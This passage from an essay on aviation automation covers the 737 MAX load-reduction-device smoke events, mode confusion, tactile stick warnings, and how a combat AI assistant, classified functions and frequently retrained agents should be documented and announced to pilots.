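Another automatic function on the 737 MAX shows a gap in the duty. On 20 December 2023, a Southwest Airlines 737-8 took a bird into its left engine, a CFM LEAP-1B. Smoke filled the cockpit, and according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*, it was so thick that the captain struggled to see the instrument panel.

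The smoke appeared after the engine's load reduction device activated. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* explains that when the fan is severely damaged, the device separates the fan rotor from the rest of the engine to keep vibration from damaging the surrounding structure. The separation can damage the engine's oil system and let smoke into the cockpit or cabin through the air supply.

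The device worked, but the pilots had to deal with the smoke it caused. NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* found that pilots could reduce the smoke themselves, and that planned software would probably do so faster by closing a valve automatically. In June 2025 the board urgently recommended that the FAA make sure airlines tell their crews about the smoke, with emphasis on the steps Boeing had added to its manuals. It also recommended that regulators require the software once it was ready. According to Mexico Business News' *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26* (2025), Boeing planned to have it ready by early 2026.

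Southwest had already told its crews about the problem after two such events in 2023, according to Air Freight News. Pilots at other airlines depended on what their employers told them, and the urgent recommendation came 18 months after the cockpit filled with smoke. Europe's regulator, EASA, also sent airlines with LEAP engines a bulletin, *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), but its recommendations were not mandatory.

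The 2020 duty would probably not have required the manual to describe the device. The device acts without a crew command, but it does not operate a flight control, and the loss of thrust comes mainly from the damaged engine. The third category might cover the smoke, because the FAA's definition of a hazardous failure includes one that leaves the crew too distressed or overloaded to work reliably. But the manufacturer would have to give that information only to the FAA, and only if it had anticipated the failure. In addition, the duty applies to the holder of the aircraft's type certificate, and the engine has its own type certificate.

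A better rule would be to include a function in the manual if its action or side effects could require the pilot to respond promptly. This would cover the load reduction device and MCAS but leave out the many automatic functions that need no response. It would also shorten the description, since a pilot in a smoke-filled cockpit needs the steps that stop the smoke more than an account of how the rotor separates.

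### Strong, silent automation

Even a complete manual cannot show a pilot which function is acting at a given moment. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automated systems, investigated this problem in airline cockpits from the early 1990s. They studied mode confusion, in which the pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

The usual example of pilots mistaking the autopilot's mode is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. One knob set either the descent angle or the descent rate, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the pilots had probably entered "33" for a 3.3° descent while the autopilot was in descent-rate mode, where it meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 145 knots a 3.3° descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft came down about four times as fast as the crew intended.

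In a 1994 experiment, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a mission in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Most of the difficulties came from pilots losing track of which mode the automation was in, or not fully understanding how the system's parts fitted together. They later had A320 pilots fly a full simulated flight and found that more advanced automation had not removed the problem. Pilots had more opportunities to miss something the system was doing by itself, or to step in too late.

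Sarter and Woods called automation "strong" when it can do a lot without being asked and "silent" when it gives little sign of what it is doing. Woods and Sidney Dekker returned to the idea in 2024, in a review of automated systems that are also wrong. The three conditions are separate, which helps in sorting the cases:

- The protection on the A340 over the Atlantic was strong and silent, but its data reflected real turbulence.
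- Auto GCAS is strong, but the chevrons on the display show that it is about to act.
- MCAS was strong, nearly silent and wrong.

Having automation announce more of what it is doing is often the easiest of the three improvements, because the system's behavior doesn't have to change. But an announcement can include only what the computer has calculated. If the A340's display had shown "angle-of-attack protection", the crew would have known to push the stick forward. The same message on Lufthansa's A321 would also have been true, but the crew would still have had to work out that two vanes were frozen.

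### Warnings felt through the stick

Pilots can miss a change on a display when they are not looking at it. In a 1999 simulator study, Aaron Sklar and Sarter compared visual signals with vibrations on the skin for telling pilots that the automation had changed mode by itself. Pilots who felt the vibrations noticed more of the changes and responded faster, and the vibrations did not interfere with their visual tasks.

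The stick is an obvious place for such a signal because the pilot's hand is already there. Boeing gives its pilots this information through the force needed to move the column. Lombaerts and colleagues compared the cues for each Airbus protection and found none that the pilot could feel. They then designed an alternative that lets the pilot feel some of the limits through the stick.

| Limit | Conventional Airbus cues | Experimental design |
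|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack and low speed | Speed scale and a sound | Speed scale and stick force |
| Load factor | None | Stick force |
| Pitch | Main display | Main display |
| Bank | Main display | Main display |

Pilots get the least notice of load-factor protection, because an Airbus does not signal that the computer has limited a pull to 2.5 g. That may not matter to a pilot who is told to pull all the way back and leave the rest to the computer, but it would matter to one who is wondering why the aircraft will not climb more steeply.

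Re-estimating the limits in flight also keeps the stick's warning accurate. Suppose ice removes a fifth of the wing's maximum lift. By the lift equation, an aircraft with a minimum speed of 120 knots now needs 120/√0.8, or about 134 knots. A limit fixed at 120 knots would give no warning between 134 and 120, but an adaptive one can push back on the stick at 134. Lombaerts and colleagues also subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated lift. If that allowance is 5% of the clean wing's maximum lift, the warning begins at about 139 knots. Pilots would get it earlier than they strictly need it, the same compromise that Auto GCAS's designers faced with nuisance activations.

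Airline crews used the system to fly several difficult approaches and landings in a research simulator at Delft University of Technology, on a model that closely resembled an A320. Lombaerts and colleagues report that the algorithms supported the crews significantly and helped to avoid loss of control. The result is encouraging for adaptive protection, but it is weaker evidence for stick forces alone, because the system also changed the limits that the computer enforced.

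Pilots also find it hard to ignore a false warning that they can feel. The stick shaker on Lion Air 043 kept running because one vane gave false readings. The F-16's stick barely moves, which gives the designer little travel in which to build up a force, so a short vibration might work better in that fighter.

### What a combat AI assistant should announce

A fighter pilot may have only a few seconds to understand what the assistant is doing. People speak at roughly two and a half words a second, so "Missile warning from the right, recommend breaking left unless you cancel now" takes nearly five seconds to say, half the flight time of the missile in the earlier example. "Break left" takes less than one second.

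The message therefore has to be short, and the pilot has to learn the rest in advance. The assistant could divide its notice like this:

| What the pilot needs to know | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pilot or the agent is flying | At every change, in both directions | A vibration in the stick and a distinct tone |
| What the aircraft is about to do | Before it starts, if there is time | One or two spoken words, with an arrow on the display |
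| That the agent has lost data or can no longer help | At once | A sound and a short message |
| Why the agent acted | When the pilot asks, or after landing | The display and a recording |

The table leaves out how to stop the agent because the method should always be the same, so that the pilot doesn't lose a second or two being told which switch to use.

The third row is easy to overlook, but Air France 447 shows how dangerous suddenly losing a protection can be. An assistant that usually warns of missiles should clearly announce when it stops watching for them. Otherwise the pilot may assume that silence means no missile is coming, much as the missing AOA DISAGREE alert could mislead a MAX pilot.

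The assistant should not announce everything. If it changed course every five seconds in a fight and announced each turn, the pilot would hear 12 messages a minute and soon stop listening. It would be better for the pilot and the assistant to agree on a plan before the fight, and for the assistant to announce only departures from it. If the pilot has told the assistant to stay on the defensive, it need not announce each defensive turn, but it should warn the pilot before turning towards the enemy. However, this rule requires the assistant to estimate what the pilot expects, and that estimate may also be wrong.

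Recordings are important when a pilot was unconscious, like the F-16 student in Arizona, or too busy to notice what the automation did. Without a recording, the pilot might credit or blame the wrong function and pass the mistake on to other pilots.

### Classified functions

The 2020 law applies to airliners, so it gives fighter pilots no right to a description of their aircraft's automatic functions. Air forces also have reasons for secrecy that Boeing did not. An enemy could imitate the signal that triggers an evasive turn, and a captured pilot could reveal what they had been told about the aircraft. A country that exports a fighter may also withhold some information from the buyer.

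An air force can safely keep secret why a function acts, but not what it does to the aircraft. It can withhold the radar frequencies that trigger an evasive turn, the range at which the turn begins and the method for telling a missile from a decoy. The pilot still has to know that the aircraft may turn by itself, how hard it can turn, what the turn feels like and how to stop it. Similarly, the 2020 law requires manuals to describe how a system operates and what to do when it malfunctions, but does not require them to include the computer code.

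Pilots are worse off if they aren't told what triggers a function, even when the function is secret. Boeing's first bulletin described what MCAS did but not when it would activate, so pilots who read it could not have known that flap position mattered. For a secret function, it would help to give pilots a broad condition, such as "may turn the aircraft when the missile warning is on". Pilots could also practise the manoeuvre in a simulator without learning what triggers it.

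Some functions may have effects on the aircraft that are classified above the pilot's clearance. Such a function should be allowed to advise or to operate equipment that does not affect the flight path, but it should not be connected to the controls, because a pilot who does not know it exists cannot tell its actions from a fault and might reasonably switch off something else.

### Manuals for software that keeps changing

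Conventional control laws rarely change, and an engineer can write down what each change does. A combat agent that learns by trial and error has no list of rules to copy into a manual. Its makers can retrain it overnight, and the new version may turn left where the old one turned right, even though nobody chose that change.

If an agent changed every week, as Centaur did during its trials, and pilots needed half an hour to study each version, they would spend about 26 hours a year studying and would have to unlearn the previous version each time. The three business days the FAA proposed for reporting a material change would take up more than half of each working week.

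The developer could instead run both versions through the same simulated situations and compare their responses. Suppose the new version responds differently in 40 out of 1,000. If a pilot meets five situations like these in a typical flight, the chance of meeting at least one changed response is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Pilots could practise the most important of the 40 changed cases before flying with the update, and skip the other 960. The comparison would miss changes in situations the developer did not simulate.

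The manual should describe only what retraining cannot change, such as the largest load the agent may command, the boundaries it may not cross, how the pilot takes back control and what the agent must announce. Software outside the agent should enforce those limits so that they hold whatever the agent has learned. A short note with each version can list the changes in behaviour.

Any decision to leave something out of the manual should expire when the software changes. The FAA group agreed to omit MCAS based on a description that Boeing had already made obsolete, and MCAS stayed out of the manual for more than two years. If new versions come out weekly, the same mistake could happen with each one.
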